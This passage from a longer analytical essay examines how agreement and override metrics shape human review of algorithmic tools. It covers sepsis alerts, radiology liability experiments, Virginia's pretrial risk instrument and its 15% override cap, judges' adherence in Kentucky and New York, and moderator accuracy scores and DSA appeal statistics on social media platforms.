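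These are individual workers' accounts, and people are more likely to tell a reporter about times they were right. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024) reports a survey by the union National Nurses United in which 40% of respondents said they couldn't override algorithms' predictions about patients. The union wants nurses to have the right to override AI when clinically appropriate, without threat of discipline or dismissal. Because it is campaigning on the issue, its respondents may not be typical of nurses in general.

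A rule that requires a physician's approval has an obvious medical justification, because sepsis can kill quickly and a second opinion may catch a nurse's mistake. But at a hospital with Beebe's rule, a nurse who disagrees with the alert has to find a busy physician, while a nurse who agrees can begin the protocol. Like IPIC's explanation box, the rule makes overriding more work than agreeing, and the extra work falls on the person at the bedside, who may have information the algorithm doesn't have.

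Under such a rule the nurse isn't strictly a reviewer, because only the physician can change the outcome. A nurse who doubts an alert but doesn't call anyone would leave no trace in the override log, so a low override rate could mean that the alerts were good or that nurses had stopped raising objections. The hospital could find out which by letting nurses record a disagreement without approval, even if they still had to follow the protocol in the meantime.

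### Radiologists, quality checks and juries

A radiology department could run an AI over scans that its radiologists have already read and flag those where the AI and the radiologist disagree. Rating radiologists on how often this happens could pressure them to agree with the AI, but there seems to be no public evidence of a department doing so.

The pressure to agree under such a programme would depend on what happened after a flag. If a second radiologist read the scan without knowing either answer, the programme could find mistakes by either the AI or the first radiologist. If the department simply counted flags against the first radiologist, it would be scoring them on agreement with the AI. Even with the second reading, the programme would miss every abnormality that the AI and the first radiologist both overlooked, unless the department also rechecked a sample of the scans on which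 they agreed.

Radiologists may also worry about being sued. In experiments, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 US adults a written account of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% sided against the radiologist. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that this could leave radiologists worse off than if they had missed the abnormality with no AI involved. Participants blamed the radiologist less when they also learned the AI's error rates, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* This makes sense, since ignoring a flag is easier to defend if most flags are false alarms.

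How the radiologist used the AI also mattered. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after the AI flagged it, and in the other, both before and after. Nearly 75% of jurors given the first version thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care, compared with 53% of those given the second. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so jurors seem to have given credit for first reading the scan without the AI.

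Fear of a lawsuit works like the gentler penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, because a lawsuit penalises only overrides that turn out to be wrong. The experiments tested what jurors think, not what radiologists do, and real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other before they decide. A hospital could offer some protection by having radiologists record an opinion before they see the AI's answer. This would take more time but would also show how often the AI changed their minds.

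### Using acceptance rates to find bad alerts

Tracking acceptance still helps hospitals find the kinds of alert that doctors override nearly every time. Someone should then check whether those alerts are useful. At the hospital where one pair of blood thinners caused half of the very severe interaction alerts, correcting one rule might remove thousands of interruptions. Wong and colleagues similarly recommend suppressing alerts that clinicians override for good reasons.

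Acceptance rates can also show when clinicians aren't acting on good warnings. iAfrica reports that two patients died during Penda's first study and that both deaths might have been prevented if clinicians had followed the AI's alerts. However, Penda also checked alerts that the software had generated but not shown to clinicians, so the clinicians in these two cases may not have seen the alerts.

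A low acceptance rate doesn't show why clinicians aren't following the advice. Korom and colleagues list several possible reasons: clinicians might not see an alert, might not read it, or might decide against following it. Penda's staff found that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so the alert came too late to be useful. Those clinicians would have learned from a ranking that they were doing badly, but not why. Penda coached them to write the notes during the visit.

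Checking whether overrides are right need not take much work. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reviewed eight randomly chosen overrides for each of 62 clinicians, 496 in all. That gives a fair idea of how a group handles a type of alert, but eight cases are too few to rate one person. A clinician whose overrides were appropriate 68% of the time would have about a 23% chance of getting at least half of the eight wrong.

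## Pretrial risk tools: override caps, hidden overrides and the case for conformity

Penda Health's ranking pushed clinicians to act on an AI's alerts but gave them no limit on how many they could leave unresolved. Virginia caps overrides of its pretrial risk tool at 15%. Local agencies use the tool to advise judges on whether to release people awaiting trial, and each agency has to follow the tool's recommendation at least 85% of the time.

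A pretrial officer and then a judge review the tool's output. The officer, who works for the agency, interviews the defendant in jail, fills in the tool and sends the court a recommendation. The judge then decides. The agency can count its officers' overrides and tell them to stop, but it can't stop the judge from ignoring both the tool and the officer.

### How a score becomes a recommendation

Virginia's tool is a points system. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) Instruction Manual* (2021) lists eight risk factors, which the department weighted by how well each predicted pretrial failure among released people.

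| Risk factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Current charge is a drug, theft or fraud felony | 3 |
| Already under supervision, such as probation | 2 |
| Another charge pending | 2 |
| Previous conviction | 2 |
| History of drug abuse | 2 |
| Two or more failures to appear in court | 1 |
| Two or more violent convictions | 1 |
| Unemployed when arrested | 1 |

The total puts the defendant at one of six risk levels. The software then looks up the level and the most serious charge in a grid called the Praxis, which gives a recommendation to release or detain. The recommendation is to detain for any charge at Level 6, and for a violent felony or a firearm offence from Level 3 upwards.

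Suppose a man charged with malicious wounding, a violent felony, has a previous conviction, a history of drug abuse and no job. That gives him 5 points, which is Level 3, so the recommendation is to detain him. If he had a job, he would have 4 points, which is Level 2, and the recommendation would be to release him under the strictest form of supervision.

Officers disagree about what counts as a job. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial decisions, 48 of them in Virginia, and watched officers at work. The manual requires at least 20 hours of regular work a week. One officer counted any work that filled 20 hours, whether or not the person paid tax on it. A colleague in the same agency thought the rule was 30 hours and that odd jobs didn't count. If the man in the example did odd jobs for 25 hours a week, the tool would recommend releasing him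 based on the first officer's answers and detaining him based on the second's, and neither officer would have overridden it.

### Agreement as a measure of success

*Measuring What Matters* (2011), published by the US Justice Department's National Institute of Corrections, suggests measures for pretrial programmes. A network of programme directors drafted the measures, two of which are agreement scores. The *recommendation rate* is how often a programme's recommendations follow its risk tool, and a programme can calculate it from its percentage of overrides. The *concurrence rate* is how often the court's decision matches the defendant's assessed risk. The directors called the concurrence rate "an excellent measure of success" in helping courts match supervision to risk.

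The directors classed concurrence as an outcome measure, alongside the share of defendants who come back to court. But a court that closely followed a poor tool would have high concurrence even if many defendants failed to return. The directors also said they assumed that programmes don't tailor their recommendations to what they expect the court to do. A programme judged on concurrence has a reason to do so, like the worker in Prendergast's model who reports what the boss already thinks.

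In *Measuring for Results in Pretrial Services*, Kunkel and White (2014) adapted the measures for Virginia and improved them in two ways. They classed agreement as a measure of process instead of outcome, and they separated officers' agreement with the tool from judges' agreement with officers.

The cap isn't part of the national measures, because the directors thought a single target for every programme was impractical and left each one to set its own. By April 2018 Virginia required each agency to follow the grid's recommendations at least 85% of the time, according to the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *VPRAI/Praxis Frequently Asked Questions* (2018), which also advised that a supervisor approve each override. The 2021 manual repeats the 85% rule. It also applies a separate 85% minimum to the level of supervision that officers choose for people the court has released,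 and lets officers move only one level up or down.

Neither document explains why the figure is 85% or estimates how often the tool is wrong. If the tool is wrong more than 15% of the time, an agency that stays within the cap must pass some of the tool's errors on to the judge.

Riley describes the cap as a limit on officers, but the state's text applies it to agencies, so each officer's freedom to override depends on how often colleagues do. Suppose an agency has five officers with equal caseloads and one of them overrides 40% of recommendations. The other four can then override only 8.75% on average before the agency breaks the rule. They have a reason to resent their colleague, and a manager has a reason to speak to that officer, even if that officer's overrides are the best in the office.

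The National Institute of Corrections has since published a second edition of its measures, after surveying agency directors about which ones worked in practice and which were problematic. *Indiana Pretrial Outcome and Performance Measures* (2022), by the Pretrial Committee of the Judicial Conference, drew on that edition, so programmes elsewhere may now measure agreement differently from how the 2011 edition suggested.

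### Overrides that leave no record

One Virginia officer told Riley he overrode the tool so freely that the state asked him about it. He was never punished, but he understood that his compliance rate was "reviewed from time to time." An officer in a neighbouring jurisdiction believed nobody should ever override the tool.

Officers can also disagree with the tool without recording an override. One told Riley that when a defendant was close to the line between release and detention, the officer would go back and change the answers on employment and drug abuse to see whether the recommendation changed. The officer said it usually didn't, but when it did, the officer sometimes kept the new answer if it seemed legitimate. These two factors are easier to adjust than the others because they depend heavily on an interview. For "history of drug abuse", worth two points, one officer looked for convictions,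 counselling or failed tests, while another relied on conversation with the defendant.

Officers can also accept the recommendation and then argue against it in writing. The state's software has a box for anything that makes the defendant more or less of a risk than the score suggests, such as a conviction that is 20 years old. The manual invites these comments, and they are sensible things to tell a judge, but Riley points out that they also let officers get around the override cap.

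The software counts an officer as agreeing with the tool when the officer's recommendation matches the grid's. It therefore misses disagreement that an officer expresses by changing an answer, because the grid's recommendation changes too and the two match. It also misses disagreement written as a note in the box, because the note isn't part of the comparison.

Suppose officers complete 1,000 assessments and disagree with the tool's original recommendation in 220. They record 140 overrides. In 30 cases they adjust an answer until they get the recommendation they want, and in 50 they accept the recommendation but write a note that steers the judge away from it. The agency reports 86% agreement and passes, although officers actually agreed with the original recommendation in 78% of cases.

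Changed answers can also spoil later tests of the tool. Suppose an officer switches a defendant from "unemployed" to "employed" to get a recommendation for release, and the defendant returns to court. The database now contains a correct recommendation that the tool wouldn't have made from the original answers. A researcher who used those records to check the tool's accuracy would credit the tool with the officer's judgment.

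The state could look for this by saving the first answers and every later change. It could also compare how often officers record a defendant as employed when one point would change the recommendation with how often they do so when it wouldn't. A large difference would be hard to explain by chance.

Some recorded overrides aren't disagreements. In an example from the 2018 guidance, the grid assigns a released defendant to simple monitoring, with no office visits, but the bail conditions include drug testing. The officer has to raise the supervision level so that the defendant will come in, and must log this as an override even though the judge made it necessary. This affects the agreement rate for supervision but not for release.

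Riley's interviews show how officers hide disagreement, but not how common this is. The officer who adjusted answers also didn't say the cap was the reason. Staff in places without a formal override did similar things. In one, the head of pretrial services took cake to judges' meetings and added supervisors' written accounts to the case papers. In Kentucky, a central office calculates the scores and officers have little chance to adjust them, but officers can still influence judges through the investigative reports the state's supreme court requires. Removing Virginia's cap would probably reduce hidden overrides without ending them.

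### Officers who override to avoid blame

Some of the officers Riley met feared trouble for agreeing with the model, whereas reviewers in the earlier examples mostly feared trouble for disagreeing with it. One officer never recommended bail for people charged with child sex offences because of how it would look, even though these defendants often have no record and therefore low scores. Another recommended against release in rape cases so that nobody could blame the agency if the defendant raped someone else. This officer preferred to override the model and leave it to the judge to order release.

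To protect itself after uncomfortable conversations with prosecutors, one agency began printing on every report a disclaimer that the recommendation came from the software and didn't reflect anyone's professional opinion.

These accounts support some kind of limit on overrides. Mistaken detentions rarely come to light, so an officer who wants to stay out of trouble will override towards detention. A cap limits those overrides, but it limits overrides towards release just as much. An agency that has used up its 15% on defendants with frightening charges will have no overrides left for a man whose only conviction is 20 years old.

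The cap also makes an officer's agreement less useful to the judge. An officer with few overrides left may recommend detention only because the tool did, and a judge who sees both recommendations might mistake them for two independent opinions.

### What judges are agreeing with

A judge's agreement rate depends on whether the decision is compared with the tool or with the pretrial officer. *Examining Adherence to the Public Safety Assessment and Release Conditions Matrix* (Bechtel, Grodensky and colleagues, 2024) covers 8,486 people in a large county in the south-eastern United States in 2017 and 2018. The county had recently adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used tool based on age and criminal history. Judges' decisions matched the pretrial officers' recommendations 53% of the time.

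The county's grid only matches scores to conditions of release and never recommends detention, yet the officers had recommended detention in 78% of cases. In 91% of the disagreements, the judge released someone whom the officer wanted to detain. On the choice between release and detention, those judges were closer to the grid than the officers were. The 53% figure therefore doesn't show widespread rejection of the tool, and a court administrator who used it to demand more agreement would have moved decisions further from the tool.

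In other places, judges have been harsher than the tool. Bechtel and colleagues describe a study by Copp and others of a different south-eastern district, where judges followed the recommendations of Virginia's tool less than half the time. The judges tended to choose stricter conditions, which seemed to affect Black and Latino defendants in particular.

Judges may not use a tool the way they say they do. In a survey that Bechtel and colleagues cite, 80% of judges in places with the PSA said it always or often informed their decisions, but "informed" could mean anything from following it to glancing at it.

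### How a recommendation protects a judge in Kentucky

A recommendation can affect judges' decisions even when their overrides aren't capped. Kentucky's judges could already see risk scores before June 2011, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter item about Albright's research. From that month they also received a recommendation, but only when the score was below a cut-off. Albright compared cases with and without recommendations and found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases.

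The judges had the scores with or without the recommendation, so it added little to what they knew about the defendant. Albright suggests that it reduced their liability for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can cite it. The effect is close to that of the gentler penalty in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, which applies only to overrides that prove wrong.

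Such effects may not last. Riley cites research, including Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, suggesting that tools often do little to reduce jail populations and that any gains fade, sometimes within months. Riley also cites Albright's earlier Kentucky paper, from 2019, as evidence that judges' overrides tend to favour white defendants.

### New York City's judges, 2021 to 2023

New York City has much more detailed figures on judges' overrides. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) analysed 251,917 decisions from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool scores defendants from 0 to 25, where a higher score means they are more likely to attend court. It then recommends unconditional release (no bail and no supervision), recommends against it, or recommends that the judge consider all options.

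| Most serious charge | Cases where the tool recommended unconditional release | Judges followed that recommendation | Judges followed a recommendation against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% | 96% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% | 89% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% | 75% |

In felony cases, judges readily followed the tool's advice against unconditional release but often departed from its other recommendations. Most of their overrides were stricter than what the tool recommended.

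An agreement score would be a poor way to evaluate these judges because it would mostly measure leniency. The tool recommended unconditional release in 88% of all cases and advised against it in 9%. If the cases with no firm recommendation are left out, a judge who released everyone unconditionally without reading the case files would agree with the tool about 91% of the time. Data from the Bronx show the same problem. Judges there followed 72% of recommendations for unconditional release in nonviolent felony cases, compared with 58% in Brooklyn and roughly 40% in the other three boroughs. They were also the least likely to follow a recommendation against unconditional release. The simplest explanation is that Bronx judges release more people, whatever the tool recommends.

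Agreement can also change quickly. In Queens, judges followed 38% of recommendations for unconditional release in violent felony cases in 2021 and 27% in 2023, with similar drops for other charges. Queens was the only borough where agreement fell for all three kinds of charge.

Judges followed the tool's recommendations for unconditional release less often for Black and Hispanic defendants than for white defendants. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended unconditional release, judges granted it to 43% of white defendants, 32% of Hispanic defendants and 26% of Black defendants. They set bail or ordered detention for 29%, 39% and 44% respectively. The tool had recommended unconditional release at almost the same rate for each group. After Goh and colleagues adjusted for charges, criminal history, housing and other differences, the gap between Black and white defendants in unconditional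 release fell from 17 percentage points to 9.

Goh and colleagues argue that judges count some facts twice. A missed court date already lowers a defendant's score, so a judge who rejects a release recommendation because of that date is giving it extra weight. This probably explains part of why judges override the tool, but people who get the same recommendation also differ in risk. Someone with 19 points is less likely to return to court than someone with 25, yet both get the same recommendation. In violent felony cases, judges granted unconditional release to 39% of people with a perfect score and 17% of those with 19 to 22 points, so they may partly have been responding to risk that the tool measured.

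It is harder to explain why judges refused it to 61% of people with a perfect score. In a recent validation of the tool, 96% of people with that score attended every court date. That figure covers only defendants who were free before trial. Those kept in jail might have been less likely to attend, but they would have had to be very different for court attendance alone to justify so many refusals.

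Many judges may have been considering something other than court attendance. They followed a recommendation for unconditional release in 48% of violent felony assault cases but only 11% of firearm and weapons cases, although research has linked felony weapons charges to better court attendance. New York law doesn't allow judges to set bail because they think someone is dangerous, but it does tell them to consider several factors that the tool leaves out, and amendments in 2022 added any history of using or possessing firearms. A judge who is worried about a shooting isn't making a mistake about court attendance, so more evidence that the tool predicts attendance well would not change that judge's mind.

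Goh and colleagues also couldn't tell whether judges had looked at the recommendation. Some of the recorded overrides may be decisions by judges who never read it.

### The case for conformity

The case for making reviewers follow the tool rests on how bad their overrides can be. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges' bail decisions in one US city, using data that start in October 2016, according to its publisher, the NBER. It developed ways to estimate the accuracy of each judge's overrides, even though nobody can observe how a detained person would have behaved if released. When overriding the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have done, and most made overrides that were no better than random.

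These judges resemble the hypothetical Team B, whose review did more harm than good. Seeing the defendant and hearing the lawyers did not improve their decisions. If their overrides are also harsher on Black defendants, as overrides were in New York, following the tool more often would make decisions more accurate and more equal.

Research elsewhere offers some support. Bechtel and colleagues describe a study of Lucas County, Ohio, where missed court dates and new arrests fell after the county adopted the PSA. They also cite research in Indiana, where defendants whose judges followed the tool's guidelines were released at higher rates and spent less time in jail. Neither result proves that conformity was the cause. Other things can change in a county when it adopts a tool, and judges may find guidelines easiest to follow in straightforward cases.

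The fairness argument for restricting overrides doesn't hold everywhere. In Allegheny County, the racial disparity in child welfare investigations was smaller because staff departed from the risk tool than it would have been under the tool alone. Whether overrides widen or narrow a disparity depends on the tool, the staff and the decision, so a court would have to check its own records before restricting overrides on grounds of fairness.

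### The judges who beat the algorithm

The other 10% of judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness when they overrode it. A cap on overrides applies to these judges too, so it could block some overrides that would have improved decisions.

Suppose ten judges each hear 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers, and override the tool in 200. Nine judges are right in 40% of their overrides and the tenth in 70%. Under a 15% cap, each judge gives up 50 overrides chosen at random.

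| Rule | Wrong decisions in 10,000 cases, compared with always following the tool |
|---|---|
| No limit | 280 more |
| 15% cap for everyone | 210 more |
| No overrides | The same |
| Only the tenth judge may override | 80 fewer |

The cap removes a quarter of the damage. It does worse than a complete ban, because nine judges still make 150 bad overrides each, and much worse than a rule that exempts the good judge. In practice the good judge would probably give up the weakest overrides first, so the cap would do slightly better than this. But if we take the findings of Angelova and colleagues at face value, a 15% limit is too high for most judges, who should hardly ever override the algorithm, and too low for the few who should override it whenever they see fit.

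The findings are also about judges, while Virginia's cap applies to officers. Officers interview defendants in person and may learn things that never come up in a short hearing. They may also worry more about blame. The judges' results therefore don't show whether officers' overrides are better or worse.

### What counts as being right

Any finding that a human did worse than an algorithm depends on how researchers define a mistake. Pretrial tools usually predict missed court dates and new arrests. If researchers also evaluate decisions by those outcomes, the tool has an advantage, because it was built to predict them and the judge may have had other goals.

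Arrests are a particularly doubtful standard. They depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do, so two people who behave identically can have different chances of arrest. A judge who allows for that could look less accurate than an algorithm that doesn't. Even the definition of a violent offence varies. A pretrial manager in a rural county told Riley that counties in the same state scored the PSA differently because the state had told each one to fill in the software in whatever way made most sense.

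Some overrides serve purposes that arrest records don't capture. One officer told Riley about recommending jail for homeless daily heroin users because they might otherwise die. If such a person would have overdosed without being arrested first, a test based on arrests would count the officer's recommendation as an error. Jailing people for their own protection may be wrong or unlawful, but neither objection concerns predictive accuracy.

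These problems weaken the case for conformity less in New York, where the law directs judges to focus on court attendance and the tool predicts it. They matter more where the law also directs judges to protect the public, since arrest records are then a large part of the evidence.

Experiments avoid some of the problems of comparing judges with one another. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which a judge received the PSA's results in some cases and not in others. Riley lists it among the studies that suggest such tools often have a negligible effect on how many people are in jail. The trial tested the effect of showing the results to a judge who could still ignore them. A small effect on the jail population could mean that the judge disregarded a good tool or that the judge was right to disregard it, so it doesn't give Virginia a reason to make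 officers follow a tool.

### A cap or feedback

A cap on overrides is easy to run because it doesn't require knowing whether the reviewer or the model was right, but this is also its main fault. The evidence from judges is a good reason to find out how each person's overrides turn out, but not to allow everyone the same number.

Researchers who have worked closely with judges tend to recommend feedback. For *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges in three places that used the PSA, and they proposed regular exchanges between judges and the researchers who develop the tools. Goh and colleagues suggest training New York's judges and regularly sending them information about how well the tool works. They consider complete agreement with the tool neither realistic nor desirable. Feedback is a reasonable proposal, but neither group tested whether it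 improves decisions.

Badly designed feedback could make judges' decisions worse. A monthly list of bad outcomes would include mistaken releases but no mistaken detentions, so judges would learn from it to detain more people.

Courts can correct for some of this by comparing judges. If Bronx judges unconditionally release 72% of a group and Manhattan judges about 40%, the attendance records of the extra people released in the Bronx are some evidence of what would have happened if Manhattan judges had unconditionally released more people. Defendants in the two boroughs differ, so it would be better to compare judges who sit in the same courthouse and are assigned cases in rotation. A judge could then learn that a colleague with similar cases released twice as many people and that nearly all of them returned to court.

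Overrides towards release are easier to check. The 2011 national measures suggested that programmes track how defendants behave when the court releases them despite the programme's recommendation to detain. A state could let officers override the tool to recommend release without limit, track the results, and have a second officer review each override to recommend detention. This would focus supervisors' time where mistakes are hardest to see. It would also put more weight on avoiding needless detention than on avoiding harm by released defendants, a choice that lawmakers must make because data can't settle it.

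If the follow-up showed that one officer's overrides were consistently wrong, the agency would have good grounds to restrict that officer. Virginia's rule restricts the whole agency from the first day, and it gives officers who disagree a reason to do so in ways the agency can't follow up.

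## Moderation queues: when reviewers' decisions also become the model's answer key

When a Virginia pretrial officer changed an answer to get a different recommendation, the altered record could mislead anyone who later tested the tool. Social media companies rely far more heavily on such records, using moderators' decisions both to check their software and to train it. An error that a moderator lets through can therefore end up in the next model's training data.

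### One post's route through the queue

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes most of the steps. When someone posts a video of, say, a street fight, Facebook's software checks whether it matches anything Meta has already removed. If it doesn't, a *classifier*, an AI model that sorts items into categories, estimates how likely the video is to break a rule. Depending on the result, the software removes the video, shows it to fewer people, leaves it alone or sends it to a human moderator. Moderators get both posts that users have reported and posts that the software has picked out, with the most serious and fastest-spreading first.

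Moderators see different information on their screens. Some of Facebook's reviewers have a tool that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations. Others see the software's interpretation of the post. The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025), a Bloomberg article based on interviews with 13 moderators, describes the work of Kevin (a pseudonym), who screens videos from sub-Saharan Africa for a TikTok contractor. The AI has pointed to a low fuel gauge on a dashboard when it should have pointed to the speedometer, which read 200 kilometres an hour. It might also circle a young child's face and give the age as 17. Kevin corrects these mistakes and adds detailed labels.

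The moderator decides whether the video stays up and records which rule it breaks, if any. An auditor may check the decision later, and the person who posted the video can complain if Facebook removes it. Meta then uses the moderators' labels to train its classifiers and update its lists of known violations. The 2020 survey *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* called such labels crucial for training. People who rate chatbot answers for AI laboratories supply training data in much the same way.

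If the classifier labels the fight video harmless and the moderator wrongly agrees, the video stays up and also becomes a training example of a harmless video.

### How moderators get an accuracy score

Employers commonly assess moderators by checking a sample of their decisions, according to *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from the professional association TSPA. A moderator's accuracy score is the share of those decisions that match the checker's answer.

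TBIJ's *TikTok workers sue employer over ‘union-busting’ firings* (2025) draws on interviews with 13 current and former moderators in Turkey who reviewed TikTok videos for the contractor Telus Digital. Telus compared their decisions with those of a separate team and required at least 94% accuracy. Gebrekidan's *Unveiling* (2026), a report supported by a trade union, draws on interviews with 11 TikTok workers in London. Quality analysts there settle disagreements about a post, and a moderator who scores below 90% at least three times in a row can be put on a performance improvement plan. In Gizmodo's *YouTube moderators reportedly review up to 300 pieces of content every day*, former moderators described an expected error rate of 2% to 5%.

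These scores affect people's income. The London workers said lower accuracy meant lower pay, and one said a colleague who scored 0.2% higher might get a bonus that he would miss. They also had a target of 172 videos an hour, which leaves about 21 seconds for each.

Small differences in an accuracy score are mostly luck. If an auditor checks 200 of a moderator's decisions, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half of one decision. A moderator who is right 92% of the time would score below 90% on about 12% of such samples. Requiring three low scores in a row is a sensible protection, since that moderator would score below 90% on all of any given three audits only about once in 500 times.

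The score also counts every mistake equally. TSPA's guide points out that wrongly banning someone who hasn't used a platform for years probably does much less harm than wrongly banning a large company that depends on it every day.

### Who supplies the right answer

In the workplaces described above, other people decided the right answer. No public document appears to show TikTok, Meta, YouTube or any of their contractors scoring moderators on agreement with a model. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) comes closest, proposing that language models read moderators' written decisions and look for vague reasoning or misunderstandings. But the evidence comes from only a few dozen workers, and companies publish little about how they audit moderators, so they could be scoring agreement directly without outsiders knowing.

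An answer key written by people can still contain the model's mistakes if those people see the model's label before they decide. Suppose the model mislabels 10% of posts, and anyone who sees its labels corrects a fifth of the errors and never changes a correct label. The table shows how two moderators would score under different answer keys.

| Who supplies the right answer | Wrong answers in the key | Score of a moderator who is always right | Score of a moderator who copies the model |
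|---|---|---|---|
| A flawless auditor who can't see the label | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| An auditor who sees the label | 8% | 92% | 98% |
| A majority of three auditors who see the label | 9% | 91% | 99% |
| The model | 10% | 90% | 100% |

If the auditor sees the label, the moderator who is always right would miss a 94% target, while the one who copies the model would easily meet it. The employer would have unintentionally created an agreement score. A majority vote of three auditors makes this slightly worse, because two of them have to notice the same error. If each independently notices one error in five, at least two will notice a given error only about 10% of the time.

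The moderator who is always right could dispute the auditor's decisions, but one of the London workers called disputes stressful and a waste of everyone's time. A moderator with 21 seconds for each video may decide to agree next time.

It isn't publicly known whether the auditors at Telus or TikTok see the model's label, but there is some reason to think that seeing it would influence them. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues which suggested that wrong explanations from a model might change people's minds about whether a post was hate speech. The participants were crowdworkers, who may be easier to sway than professionals.

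Model assistance can also make reviewers more accurate. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024) describes a pilot on a live review queue in which a system using a Google language model automated 41.5% of decisions. The system also raised human raters' precision (the share of posts they flagged that broke a rule) and recall (the share of violations they found) by 9 to 11 percentage points. A company therefore has good reason to show moderators the model's output in ordinary work, but much less reason to show it to the people who write the answer key.

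### What platforms report about reversals

No platform seems to publish how often its moderators override the software, and the only figures are individual moderators' impressions. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a moderation firm in Kazakhstan, told Bloomberg that the AI's suggestions were wrong about 80% of the time and that she and her colleagues didn't look at them. Kevin put the failure rate at up to 70%. These estimates also cover only the posts that reach moderators, which are probably harder than those the software handles alone. TikTok said its use of AI to support moderation was at a very early stage.

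The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many user complaints they received and whether they upheld or reversed the original decision, as Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains. Either software or a person may have made the original decision, so a reversal doesn't necessarily mean that a person overrode the software.

The European Commission announced in February 2026 that users had appealed 165 million decisions internally since the right to complain took effect, and that platforms had reversed 30% of them. Maynard compiled the platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 in a personal blog, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*.

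| Complaints | Period | Number | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All very large platforms that disclosed outcomes | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| TikTok | July–December 2025 | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | July–December 2025 | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Snapchat | July–December 2025 | 130,767 | 11.8% |
| Facebook, about posts it removed | January–June 2025 | 2.25 million | 34.9% |
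| Facebook, from people who had reported a post | January–June 2025 | 1.94 million | 9.8% |

YouTube's low reversal rate could mean that YouTube makes fewer mistakes than TikTok, is less willing to admit them, or receives weaker complaints. YouTube also issued about 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded complaints" in the same six months, which fits either of the last two explanations. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes, so the overall rate excludes it.

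How often complaints succeed depends as much on the type of rule as on the platform. Facebook restored posts after 55% of complaints about nudity removals, 27% of those about spam removals and 12% of those about hateful conduct removals. Software made 94% of the nudity removals, more than 99% of the spam removals and 49% of the hateful conduct removals. The success rate did not consistently rise with automation, so these figures don't show that automated decisions are worse.

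Users who lose can take the dispute to a body independent of the platform. The European Commission reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases. By Maynard's count, platforms lost 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes decided in the second half of the year. Some of those losses are weak evidence of moderation errors. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, decides for the user by default when a platform doesn't send it the disputed content, according to its *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026).

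### Errors that nobody appeals

Facebook removed 23.8 million posts in the EU in the first half of 2025, 19.3 million of them automatically. It restored 786,034 after complaints, equal to 3.3% of the number it removed. Users complained about roughly one in ten removals. The error rate would be about 3% if all the other removals were correct, and about 35% if they were wrong as often as the ones users complained about. As with the appeals against NaviHealth's denials, the higher figure is probably too high, but there is no way to tell from the complaints by how much. Both rates are rough because some complaints concerned removals from an earlier period and a restored post wasn't always removed by mistake.

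An employer that rated moderators on successful appeals would mostly penalise wrongful removals, which would give moderators a reason to leave doubtful posts up. People whose posts are wrongly removed have a reason to appeal, although many wouldn't bother over a comment on last week's football match, and someone who posted in a second language might not understand the notice. When Facebook wrongly leaves a post up, its author has no reason to complain, and only someone who reported it can ask for another review. A child who doesn't recognise a message as grooming will neither report it nor appeal.

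Meta's main published measure of its software's accuracy has the same gap. The "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed, was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. Meta acknowledges that the rate doesn't capture every error. For Facebook posts, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese across the 24 EU languages listed. The combined figure is presumably lower because it includes other automated actions, such as closing fake accounts. The rate was 23.1% in Italian and 10.7% in English, but Italian speakers may appeal more often.

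TikTok's figures are also hard to reconcile. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, 93.8% of them automatically. It reported that 97.6% of the automated decisions were later confirmed as accurate, which implies about 2.5 million automated mistakes. Over the same period, TikTok reversed about 7 million decisions after complaints. The complaints presumably cover other kinds of decision as well, so we can't use either number to check the other.

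Almost any error rate looks small if the denominator is large enough. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all items. If the exact figures were 0.8% and 0.08%, one in ten removals would have been a mistake.

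### Software that replaces moderators

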